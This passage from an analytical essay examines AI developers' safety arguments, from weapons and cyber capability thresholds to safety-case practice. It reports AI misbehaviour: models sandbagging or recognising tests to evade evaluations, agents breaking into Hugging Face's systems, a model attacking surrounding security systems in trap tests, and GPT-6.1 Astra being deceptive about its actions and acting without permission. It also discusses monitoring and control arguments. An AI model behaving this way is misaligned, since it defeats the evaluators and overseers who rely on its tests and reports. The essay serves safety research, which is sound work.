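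The claims also contain qualifiers of the kind Toulmin described. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Its four sub-claims are only that this is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", each for a different reason, such as experience with earlier models or the results of alignment tests. The stronger conclusion is reasonable if the reasons are independent. For example, if "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, multiplying two of each gives about 0.5%. But if models behave well because they recognise tests, the test results and the experience with earlier models could both mislead, and multiplying would exaggerate their combined weight. Anthropic lists among the chapter's limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

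Readers also can't easily tell how much a change of qualifier means. In July, Anthropic assessed the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low. By the time it released Claude Mythos 5.1, it had raised its assessment to low because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had clearly become more worried, but the risk could have doubled or grown a hundredfold.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

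Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) contains a current inability argument. Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for making known weapons, and CB-2, for making novel ones. It treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, so it relies on safeguards for known weapons and makes an inability argument only for novel ones.

The executive summary gives three reasons for that finding:

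1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's evaluations.
2. It did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1.
3. These weaknesses limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise.

The argument depends on an earlier finding about Mythos 5.1. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of that finding, Anthropic based it on several evaluations, some automated and some run by people. In CAE, the whole argument might look like this:

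- Claim C1: Opus 5.5 does not have CB-2 capabilities.
  - Argument: substitution of an earlier model for the new one.
    - Side-claim W1: A model this similar to Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses, is below the threshold if Mythos 5.1 is.
    - Claim C2: Mythos 5.1 does not have CB-2 capabilities.
      - Argument: substitution of test performance for the ability to develop a novel weapon.
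        - Side-claim W2: A model with these weaknesses cannot substitute for the experts that a novel weapon requires.
        - Claim C3: Mythos 5.1 has these weaknesses.
          - Evidence E1: Automated and human-run evaluations of Mythos 5.1.
    - Claim C4: Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1.
      - Evidence E2: Results across the evaluation portfolio.
    - Claim C5: Opus 5.5 has several of the same weaknesses.
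      - Evidence E3: The results that bear on those weaknesses.

C3, C4 and C5 have evidence. The table shows how the executive summary handles the side-claims. The card's longer chapters may support some of these claims, but many readers will rely on the summary.

| Side-claim | In the summary | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| W1: similarity to Mythos 5.1 is enough | Missing, though the argument relies on it | A measured distance from the threshold |
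| W2: the weaknesses rule out CB-2 | Merely stated, in a weaker form | Trials in which experts try to work around them |
| The evaluations cover what a novel weapon requires | Missing | Review by weapons specialists |
| Elicitation was adequate | Missing | Scores that level off as effort increases |
| The model did not sandbag | Missing | Fine-tuning on correct examples |
| The list of routes to a novel weapon is complete | Missing | Independent threat modelling |
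| The result holds after later changes | Missing | A margin for better tools |

None of the seven side-claims counts as supported. Some are probably true, and the conclusion may still be right, but the reasons in the summary mainly establish that the new model resembles an older one.

W2 needs stronger wording than the summary uses. Anthropic writes that the weaknesses "limit" the model's ability to replace experts, but such a model may still replace some of them. The weaknesses also matter less if a user can compensate for them. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that Anthropic gave two weaknesses for that model. It checked its own work unproductively and made tasks more elaborate than they needed to be. If the weaknesses of Opus 5.5 are like these, a well-resourced team would have supervisors who could tell it to stop checking and keep the plan simple.

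The word "several" creates a gap in W1. Suppose six weaknesses together ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5 shares only four of them. Those four rule out CB-2 for Opus 5.5 only if they are enough by themselves, which the finding about Mythos 5.1 doesn't establish.

### Comparing each model with the one before

Mowshowitz finds this kind of comparison sensible for Opus 5, which Anthropic compared with the larger Mythos 5, as long as someone has confirmed that a lower price and higher speed make no difference. That condition is significant because two models with the same score per attempt can differ considerably in what they offer someone with a fixed budget. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5, so the same money buys about two-thirds more work.

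A more serious problem is that small differences between successive models add up. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". To use invented figures, if the threshold were 100, Mythos 5 were at 92, and each new model were 4 points better than the last, the second new model would reach the threshold even though each differed only modestly from its predecessor. Measuring every model's distance from the threshold itself would prevent this.

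MCNAIR points out that the Mythos 5.1 determination depended heavily on human-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test that it knew of was an RNA design task from the card for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May. The laboratory trial with novices ran for eight weeks, and developers release models faster than anyone can repeat such studies. It is understandable to compare a new model with one that has already been through them, but the comparison can't be more reliable than the original finding.

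### What the CB-2 threshold leaves out

A model below the CB-2 threshold may still be able to help make a novel weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the threshold, but wrote in the same summary that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These statements can both be true because CB-2 requires a model to replace scarce experts, and a model can make a team of experts much faster without replacing any of them.

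Shortly before that judgement, Anthropic changed the wording of the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, compares the two versions in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The earlier version covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert support. The test in the later version is whether a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, not a revision of substance.

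A model that greatly speeds up an expert team but can't replace its specialists seems to meet the old wording but not the new one, though the new wording may well express what Anthropic always meant. In a safety case, the old evidence would now support a different claim, and someone would have to check whether that claim still supports the conclusion that the model is safe. If the worry is that a team will succeed sooner, showing that the model can't replace specialists doesn't address it.

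### Looking for sandbagging in transcripts

Anthropic has checked earlier models for sandbagging. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes the check on the model of that name, released in February 2026. Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous capability evaluations, including some from partly trained versions of the model, and used a model to search the transcripts for sandbagging or refusals. Mowshowitz objects that this works only if a model that hides its abilities also writes about doing so. He reports that Anthropic thinks a sandbagging model wouldn't always mention what it was doing but would probably mention it at least once.

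Whether this position holds depends on how often the model sandbags and how often it mentions doing so. If a model sandbagged in 2% of transcripts and mentioned it in 10% of those, a sample of 1,000 transcripts would contain no mention about 14% of the time, so the check would work fairly well. If the model mentioned it in only 1% of the sandbagged transcripts, the sample would contain no mention about 82% of the time. Nobody knows which rate of mention is closer to the truth, and models that suspect they are being tested rarely write that they do.

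Mowshowitz also describes a test of whether Opus 4.6 could choose good moments for harmful actions. Anthropic reported that it had under-elicited the model, which undermined its confidence in the low score. Without that disclosure, a reader would take the score as reassuring. A CAE diagram would show the under-elicitation as a defeater of the side-claim that elicitation was adequate.

### The claim about AI research

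In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic also states that the model is far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures don't show a sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI. This argument about AI research is more direct than the one about weapons because Anthropic can watch its own staff use the model, while nobody can watch a weapons programme use it. Anthropic therefore needs no proxy task for that part of the claim.

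The main side-claim is that the measures would show a doubling if one occurred. This is hard to establish because a company may also speed up by hiring people or buying more computers, so it has to estimate how fast it would have moved without AI. Measures from before the release also mostly reflect what earlier models contributed. Capability tests are of limited help here. Mowshowitz complains that the autonomy tests were already saturated for Opus 5, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer distinguish between them. A saturated test can't support an inability argument, which depends on a low score.

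Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with its finding. METR (2026) asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR tested the model's capabilities on five tasks, with ten business days of access under an unpaid agreement. It drafted the summary and approved the final text after Anthropic had a chance to edit it. METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its work therefore supports a claim about how capable the model is, and Anthropic still needs an argument connecting that capability to the threshold.

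### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI had the opposite experience with the model it released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* classifies dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

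A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement. OpenAI assigned Astra the level, which no earlier model had reached, on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

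Some of the evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. In expert-led assessments, Astra also took over a computer through a hardened browser when the browser opened a file, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

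This evidence falls slightly short of the definition. The first condition requires "many" systems, but the examples come from one browser engine, a browser and an operating system. Amelia Glaese, a senior OpenAI researcher, told reporters that Astra works "without a person guiding each step" (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026), which is weaker than "without human intervention". OpenAI has arguably generalised from a few cases, but the generalisation leads to more safeguards, so if it is mistaken, OpenAI would lose time and money and outsiders would lose much less.

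### The burden of proof

Developers make four kinds of statement about a dangerous capability, and each needs different support:

| Statement | What the developer has to show | Doubts that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| We found no capability | The model failed the tests | Errors in running or grading the tests |
| The model lacks the capability | The tests would also have revealed the capability | Weak elicitation, sandbagging, missing routes |
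| We cannot rule out the capability | At least one serious doubt is unresolved | Evidence that resolves the doubt |
| The model has the capability | It succeeded in realistic conditions | Contamination, human help, easy targets |

The first and third statements can both be true of the same model, since a model may fail every test while the evaluators suspect that their prompts were poor. In Assurance 2.0 terms, the claim that Astra lacked Critical capabilities became unsupported on 7 August and false on 1 September. OpenAI needed successful exploits to show that the claim was false, but not to show that it was unsupported.

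Sandbagging and poor elicitation matter much less once a model succeeds at a task such as escaping from a browser, because they mainly cause capable models to fail. OpenAI could therefore base its September finding on a few striking successes. To support the opposite finding, it would have had to argue that its tests had missed nothing.

The choice of standard also affects a developer's incentive to test thoroughly. If finding no evidence of a dangerous capability is enough for a release, a developer that tests less finds less and can release sooner, even if it cannot rule the capability out. If the developer must rule the capability out, careless testing leaves it with more doubts to resolve.

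Developers have sometimes applied that standard to themselves. In 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave people a dangerous amount of help with weapons and released the model with stronger safeguards, according to an online summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). In August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the unconfirmed finding as one reason to strengthen safeguards throughout training.

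### The argument that takes over

Once OpenAI had found that Astra could cause severe harm, it had to argue that the harm wouldn't happen. It divides the risk into malicious people using the model and the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. The first calls for a control argument. For the second, OpenAI relies on both monitoring and the model's tendency to stay within its limits, so the argument has to combine control and trustworthiness.

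The division needs a claim that its pathways cover every case. Someone who stole the model's weights would be a malicious user, but most of the safeguards on the first pathway, such as filters and account monitoring, would no longer apply, so a full argument would give theft its own branch. OpenAI hadn't overlooked theft, since it had listed better protection for the weights among its steps in August.

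On the first pathway, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 of them would still get past the refusals at least once about 83% of the time. OpenAI also uses classifiers to detect misuse, and it investigates suspicious accounts afterwards. The argument therefore depends on these layers failing independently, but a disguise good enough to fool the model may also fool a classifier.

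On the second pathway, OpenAI built traps modelled on the incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, tried to do this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never tried. The strength of Astra's result as evidence depends on the number of tests, as it does when a model repeatedly fails a hacking task.

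Models that recognise tests remain a problem even after a developer gives up the inability argument. A model that recognises a trap can avoid it, just as a sandbagging model can fail a test on purpose. The new argument may be even more vulnerable to this, because it is mainly about how the model behaves when it believes its actions are real. OpenAI acknowledges that good behaviour in training is only one layer of protection, and it has added monitors that can stop a task.

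A trustworthiness argument can also get weaker from one model to the next. In a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says the company didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without permission. Developers rarely expect the next model to be worse at hacking, so an inability argument that fails for one model probably won't work for its successors. A trustworthiness argument has to be made afresh for each model, and the last result is a weaker guide to the next one.

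### What the companies' rules ask for

OpenAI's process also separates capabilities from safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, describes a Capabilities Report, which assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which explains how the protections work and how OpenAI checked them. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders. In CAE terms, the Capabilities Report contains the inability argument, and the Safeguards Report contains the argument that replaces it.

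OpenAI also has a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, which applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to legal duties in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models in external use and, in some cases, risks from models inside the company that might get around oversight.

Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes less emphasis on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on overall assessments of risk, with regular risk reports. If a new model is "significantly more capable", Anthropic has to discuss how it affects the previous risk report. This rule is sensible for a single large jump, but several modest improvements in a row might never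 trigger it. The August report also lists changes to the policy's thresholds for AI research and novel weapons, so anyone comparing two reports has to check that the thresholds match.

The policies differ in how much argument they require. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a provision in Anthropic's earlier policy requiring an "affirmative case" about models with misaligned goals. Anthropic had to identify the most immediate and relevant risks and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. This is very close to a safety case, although identifying the "most immediate and relevant" risks is easier than listing all of them.

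The provision quoted from Google DeepMind's framework requires governance bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, to review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. It doesn't help with a model that stays below the threshold because of bad prompts. A safety case therefore needs a separate argument that the evaluators would have noticed this problem.

### OpenAI's safety cases

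On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The Chinese technology site IT之家 says in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI asks for a structured safety argument before such training begins. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's hope that these documents would "ideally" become safety cases, which OpenAI describes as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

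The description doesn't specify a conclusion. The conclusion of a safety case has to be that a system is "acceptably safe", in the words of Feakins and colleagues, whereas the conclusion of an argument "about risk" could be that the risk is unknown. OpenAI's guidelines also have a different subject. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover only this stage of training, and that the safeguards come under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Safeguards like these are used in control and trustworthiness arguments. A safety case of this kind would be about whether a training run can go ahead safely, not whether a model is too weak to help an attacker.

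Several of the guidelines would improve any safety case. OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels at which this blocks further work. A developer that follows this rule has to measure test recognition rather than assume there was none. Records that nobody can alter would make the evidence about incidents more reliable. Mowshowitz's list also includes pre-mortems, in which people suppose that a plan has failed and explain why. Barrett and colleagues suggest a similar method for finding defeaters.

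The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each review the argument and could veto the training run. Senior managers would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, and training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. These rules give reviewers real power, but all the reviewers work for the company. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He considers the guidelines far better than current practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about an approach based on lists, which is the completeness problem again.

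By 18 November the wording had changed, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has "introduced new processes such as safety cases". It also says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release, which extends the reviews well beyond training. But OpenAI could have introduced a process for writing safety cases and still regard rigorous ones as an aspiration. The company also leaves the role of its senior reviewers somewhat open, saying that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review a decision.

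At the end of November OpenAI went further and proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested defining common benchmarks partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity depends less on clever prompts and tools than a hacking score does, so evaluators are probably less likely to underestimate a model by testing it badly. But perplexity is also a much weaker indicator of what the model could do to a power grid. A developer that used it as a limit would need a side-claim that models below a given level of general ability lack dangerous abilities. The developer would have to check this side-claim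 for every new model, because dangerous abilities can grow quickly from one model to the next, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol (which OpenAI had assessed at High in cybersecurity) and Astra.

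## What reviews, accidents and practitioner studies say about safety cases

Writing full safety cases would take OpenAI and its competitors a lot of work, so it matters whether putting an argument into a notation helps people reason better. British engineers have written safety cases for about sixty years, but companies rarely publish them because they contain trade secrets and admissions about remaining risks. Researchers have therefore mostly had to ask the people who write safety cases whether notation helps.

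### Interviews with practitioners

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (An assurance case is a safety case or a similar argument about another quality, such as security.) They had worked in the field for 16 years on average. Seventeen had used a structured notation such as GSN, and many said it helped them organise their material. Four criticised notations. One complained that extras such as context nodes distract people from the premises and the reasoning.

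All 19 participants relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers. Only five described checking step by step whether the premises support each conclusion, which they contrasted with checking the spelling or the style of the diagram. This is worrying for inability arguments, because a reviewer who checks only the style won't notice that a side-claim about elicitation is missing. One participant said that looking at every decomposition in a GSN case gets quite labour-intensive.

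Twelve interviewees had used defeaters. One had produced safety cases for several releases of a product before their team first tried arguing against its own case. The team then found about 25 previously unnoticed problems, about 12 of them hard to fix. This is the best evidence in the interviews that a change of method improved people's reasoning, but it is one person's recollection, and a fresh review of another kind might have found some of the same problems. The improvement also came from looking for doubts, which a team can do in any notation.

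The participants were much less enthusiastic about calculating confidence. Thirteen viewed quantitative methods negatively, one viewed them positively, and five had no clear view. The table breaks these answers down by experience.

| Experience with quantitative methods | Negative | Positive | No opinion | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had used one on a real system | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Knew of them but had not used one on a real system | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
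| Did not know of them | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unclear | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 13 critics is known to have used a quantitative method on a real system, and neither of the two people who had used one was clearly negative. The interviews therefore show that experienced engineers have not been persuaded to try these methods, but they don't show that the methods fail in use.

The critics did have good reasons, though. Some thought "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers trust numbers elsewhere in engineering and might trust this one too. Another participant imagined telling a regulator he was 86% confident a system wouldn't harm anyone, and then having to prove the 86%. Assigning the numbers would also take a lot of work. Diemert and colleagues mention an industrial case with about 500 nodes. One of the simpler methods needs two numbers per node, so somebody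 would have to choose and defend about a thousand.

The one supporter, who had used Bayesian methods, found that experts give more useful answers when they react to a starting estimate, even an arbitrary one, than when they have to produce a figure from nothing. A starting estimate can also pull people's answers towards it, so a developer who tries this with the probability of sandbagging should check whether a different starting figure changes the answer.

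Barrett and colleagues cite these interviews as a sign of serious doubt among practitioners, and note that at most two of the 19 interviewees named Assurance 2.0 as a method they had used. They still chose it for their own study because it was among the most developed methods available.

Seventeen of the 19 interviewees said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, but they were judging their own profession's work and had been recruited through the interviewers' own professional networks. Twelve said they write these arguments partly because a standard or contract requires it. Only six had used a confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy a system, which limits how much the assessments could have improved deployment decisions.

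### Experiments on readers and writers

Interviews can't show whether a notation helps readers, because people may like a diagram and still miss the flaw in it. No published experiment seems to compare how well people find flaws in the same safety argument written in GSN, CAE and prose.

At least one experiment, described in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015), has tested whether the notation people use influences the structure of the arguments they write. Even a large effect on structure would not show which structure makes mistakes easier to find.

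BlackBerry QNX goes further and writes that there is "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias, because the analyst sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. But someone writing CAE or prose usually does the same, so the objection is to the task rather than the notation. The company's other complaint, that GSN had few ways to express doubt, was specific to GSN. The challenge symbols added in 2021 largely resolve it, at least for writers who use them.

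*Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, by NASA researchers Heavner and Holloway (2017), proposes two text formats for people who find diagrams hard to read. One resembles a paper and the other uses tables. The paper format gives the main conclusion first, then an outline of everything that supports it. The arguments follow from the bottom up, so readers don't have to accept a premise before they have seen its support. Heavner and Holloway did not test either format on readers of safety arguments, and they don't say which is better.

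They relied instead on psychological studies of how people learn from texts. In some of these, readers who knew little about a subject did better with a fully explicit text, while knowledgeable readers learned more when they had to fill in some steps themselves. Leaving out steps for expert readers may suit a textbook, but it could be harmful in a safety case, because a specialist who fills in a missing step may supply a better reason than the writer had and so approve an argument that nobody has made. If a report goes from "the model solved 9 of 40 tasks" to "it cannot help a novice", an expert may assume that the evaluators fine-tuned the model, because she would have done so herself.

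Experiments in neighbouring fields give mixed results on whether diagrams help readers. *Model comprehension for security risk assessment* reports an online experiment in which 61 professionals extracted information from descriptions of security risks. They did best with tables, both in the share of relevant information they found and in the share of their answers that were correct. Diagrams with text labels came next, ahead of diagrams that relied on icons. Staron, Burden and Heldal, by contrast, report an experiment and a replication in which 87 students in Italy and Sweden understood software requirements significantly better when the documents included diagrams, and took no longer.

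These results may be compatible. The students had diagrams as part of a larger document, whereas the professionals had either a diagram or a table. Perhaps a diagram helps as a guide to a text but is a poor replacement for one. A developer could, with little extra work, give reviewers both the diagram and a written version of the same argument.

Both experiments measured how well people understand what is on the page, but not whether they notice what is missing, which is the skill that matters most for an inability argument. Suppose a reader of the GSN version of the hacking inference has to list the assumptions behind its conclusion. She can name all three ovals and get full marks without noticing that the evaluators tested the model alone, while an attacker would use the model's help. An experiment on safety cases would have to measure whether people notice such omissions, and a notation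 that does well on comprehension might do badly on that.

### The Nimrod Review

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, was scathing about the aircraft's recent safety case in the *Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had been flying for about thirty years, and that they had treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the dangers it should have found. Around 40% of the hazards they had listed were still open when the contractor presented the work as finished.

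Inferring safety from thirty years of flying is like inferring it from a low test score, since both rely on something not having happened. Both inferences are also weaker if the system has changed since the evidence was gathered. Engineers added in-flight refuelling equipment during those thirty years, so the early part of the record came from an aircraft without it. An AI developer makes a similar mistake when it relies on tests run before the model had its current tools.

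A stricter notation might have helped with the open hazards. If the engineers had recorded each one as a defeater under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the claim that the aircraft was safe would have remained unsupported until somebody dealt with them. But people who were already sure the aircraft was safe could have closed the hazards too easily or accepted them as residual risks. No notation prevents that, and something close to it seems to have happened.

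One accident can't show whether safety cases do more good than harm, because inquiries examine accidents that happened, not those that a good safety case prevented. The *Nimrod Review* does show that a large and expensive safety case can miss a fatal fault. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with shorter "risk cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

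### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that having to show that a system is safe leads people to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

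Her argument applies especially to inability arguments, because the people who want the conclusion often also produce the evidence. An evaluator who expects a model to fail may stop improving the prompt after the third attempt, and this bias would lower the score itself, before anyone interprets it.

Defenders of safety cases have several replies. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor objects that critics use the term "confirmation bias" too loosely. The contributor says it originally described someone who believes something, acts as if it were true, experiences the world as if it were true, and so comes to believe it more firmly. The contributor thinks part of this is desirable in a safety case, because if people experience the world as if the system were safe, the engineers have achieved their goal.

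This reply works for harms that show up quickly. If a lift is dangerous, its passengers will soon find out. But the reply doesn't work for rare disasters. The Nimrod aircraft seemed safe to its crews for decades, and a model that could help with a catastrophic attack would also look harmless until someone used it for one.

A better reply, in another message from the same discussion, is that engineers assess much the same documents whether or not a standard calls them a safety case, so any bias should affect both kinds of assessment equally. A system card written to announce a new product is surely at least as prone to wishful thinking as a safety case. But Leveson also proposed giving the people doing the work a different goal, and the reply doesn't rule out that this would make a difference.

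That message comes from someone who has taught logic for decades and reports seeing little confirmation bias in how students assess arguments once they have learned the subject. But students in a logic class judge arguments that someone else has written. In a safety case, confirmation bias could also affect which tests people run and which doubts they think of, and logic exercises don't involve either task.

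A different defence is that the fault lies in how companies use safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) accepts that people who write a safety case after the system is finished, to meet a documentation requirement, are likely to show confirmation bias. It proposes using the existing notations better rather than adding new ones. This fits the evidence well, since the engineers who found 25 problems changed what they were trying to do, and the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case could have listed open hazards in any format.

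Defeaters are probably the most practical reply to Leveson, because they let a team keep the argument for safety and also try to refute it. But the practitioners said they often didn't know when to stop looking for defeaters, and some worried that readers unfamiliar with the method would see a list of resolved doubts and think badly of the system. Writers can also pad a case by rewording ordinary claims as defeaters.

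### The York review of AI safety cases

Researchers who write safety cases for AI often justify the method by pointing to its use in nuclear power, aviation and other industries. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that this justification holds only if the researchers also adopt those industries' methods, which they think has happened only in part. They list 13 documents on AI safety cases as examples, and report that none of the work they cite on the subject had been formally peer reviewed.

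Their example of a badly built argument is node C2.2 of the hacking template, the claim about novel cyberattacks, which rests directly on evidence. The simpler form of CAE allows this where the reasoning is obvious. The objection is fair, though, because it isn't obvious how plans for monitoring and shutdown would establish "no risk".

Barrett and colleagues had supplied the missing argument steps a year earlier, in their hypothetical expansion of the template. The York review lists their paper in its references, but doesn't mention it in connection with C2.2. Besides the steps about detection and shutdown, they added a substitution to limit the damage. It goes from the claim that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion of damage within seven days of its detection to the claim that an attack using the AI system won't either.

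Writing this step out makes its weakness easy to see. It needs a side-claim that future attacks with AI will be no worse than past attacks without it, but novel attacks have a separate claim because they may be unlike anything people have seen. In the original template, a reader could easily have missed how much the argument depends on this assumption. The expansion is therefore a small point in favour of the York position and of notation.

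### Safe by testing or safe by design

The York review's larger complaint is that AI developers call a system safe because they couldn't find problems with it at release. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers test how an engine handles a bird strike, for example, but the engine is safe mainly because of decisions made throughout its design. In their view, a safety case should begin when development does and continue until the system is retired.

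The comparison is only partly fair to inability arguments. An engineer can explain why a turbine blade will hold because she chose the material and calculated the load. Developers don't choose how good a language model will be at hacking, since the ability emerges from training on huge amounts of text and code, and they often learn how strong it is only by testing. They rely so heavily on tests partly because they have no theory that would let them do anything else.

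Development can still provide evidence that tests can't. If a developer removes dangerous biological material from the training data, that is a reason to expect a low score, and it doesn't depend on how well the test prompts were written. Because filtering and testing would tend to fail for different reasons, evidence of filtering adds more to the test results than a second test suite run by the same team would. But a user might add the missing material later through fine-tuning or by pasting it into the conversation, so the developer would have to test for that too.

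OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning would bring safety arguments into development, as the York review recommends, but they address safeguards rather than a lack of dangerous capabilities.

The York review also notes that engineers have usually kept safety cases separate from security cases, which are about people who intend to cause harm. This makes it harder to borrow from older industries, because an argument about hackers or weapon-makers belongs at least partly to security. An incomplete list of routes to harm is more dangerous in a security case than in a safety case, because attackers look for the routes that engineers missed. Practitioners also have less experience with security cases, and only four of the 19 had written a case that was mainly about security.

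### The York diagram and the six assumptions

Feakins and colleagues offer a GSN diagram as an example of a better approach. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. The strategy below it deals with identified hazardous events one at a time. The diagram develops two of them: output that would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims.

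For each hazard, the next goal is to show that the developer has "sufficiently controlled" it. Three supporting goals cover controls during development, at deployment and after deployment. In the CBRN branch, the developer filters the training data, trains the model to withhold dangerous content, verifies users' identities and monitors the model's outputs. The evidence consists of templates with blanks, such as an "X%" fall in harmful outputs compared with earlier models.

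The table shows what the CBRN branch contains on each of the six assumptions behind an inability argument.

| Assumption | In the CBRN branch |
|---|---|
| The tasks represent the real activity | No node |
| The threshold is right | No node, and the results are changes from earlier models |
| Elicitation was adequate | No node, though one item counts the hours testers needed to get past the safeguards |
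| The model did not sandbag | No node, though the other branch has evidence about whether models know they are being tested |
| The list of risk models is complete | Covered higher up, by a node about confidence in the list of hazards |
| The result holds after later changes | Partly covered, by monitoring and by limits on who can fine-tune the model |

The hacking template states the inability assumptions much better because it has a separate claim for each of the first four. The York diagram handles later changes better, which fits York's view that a safety case should cover a system's whole life. It also has a useful node about confidence in the list, although the list is left open with "etc".

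This comparison isn't quite fair, because the York diagram contains a control argument. In a worked example elsewhere in the paper, Feakins and colleagues assume that the model has some CBRN capability, because developers can't remove everything relevant from so much training data. They then add safeguards one at a time and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A developer whose model can't help with a weapon would have little use for most of this branch.

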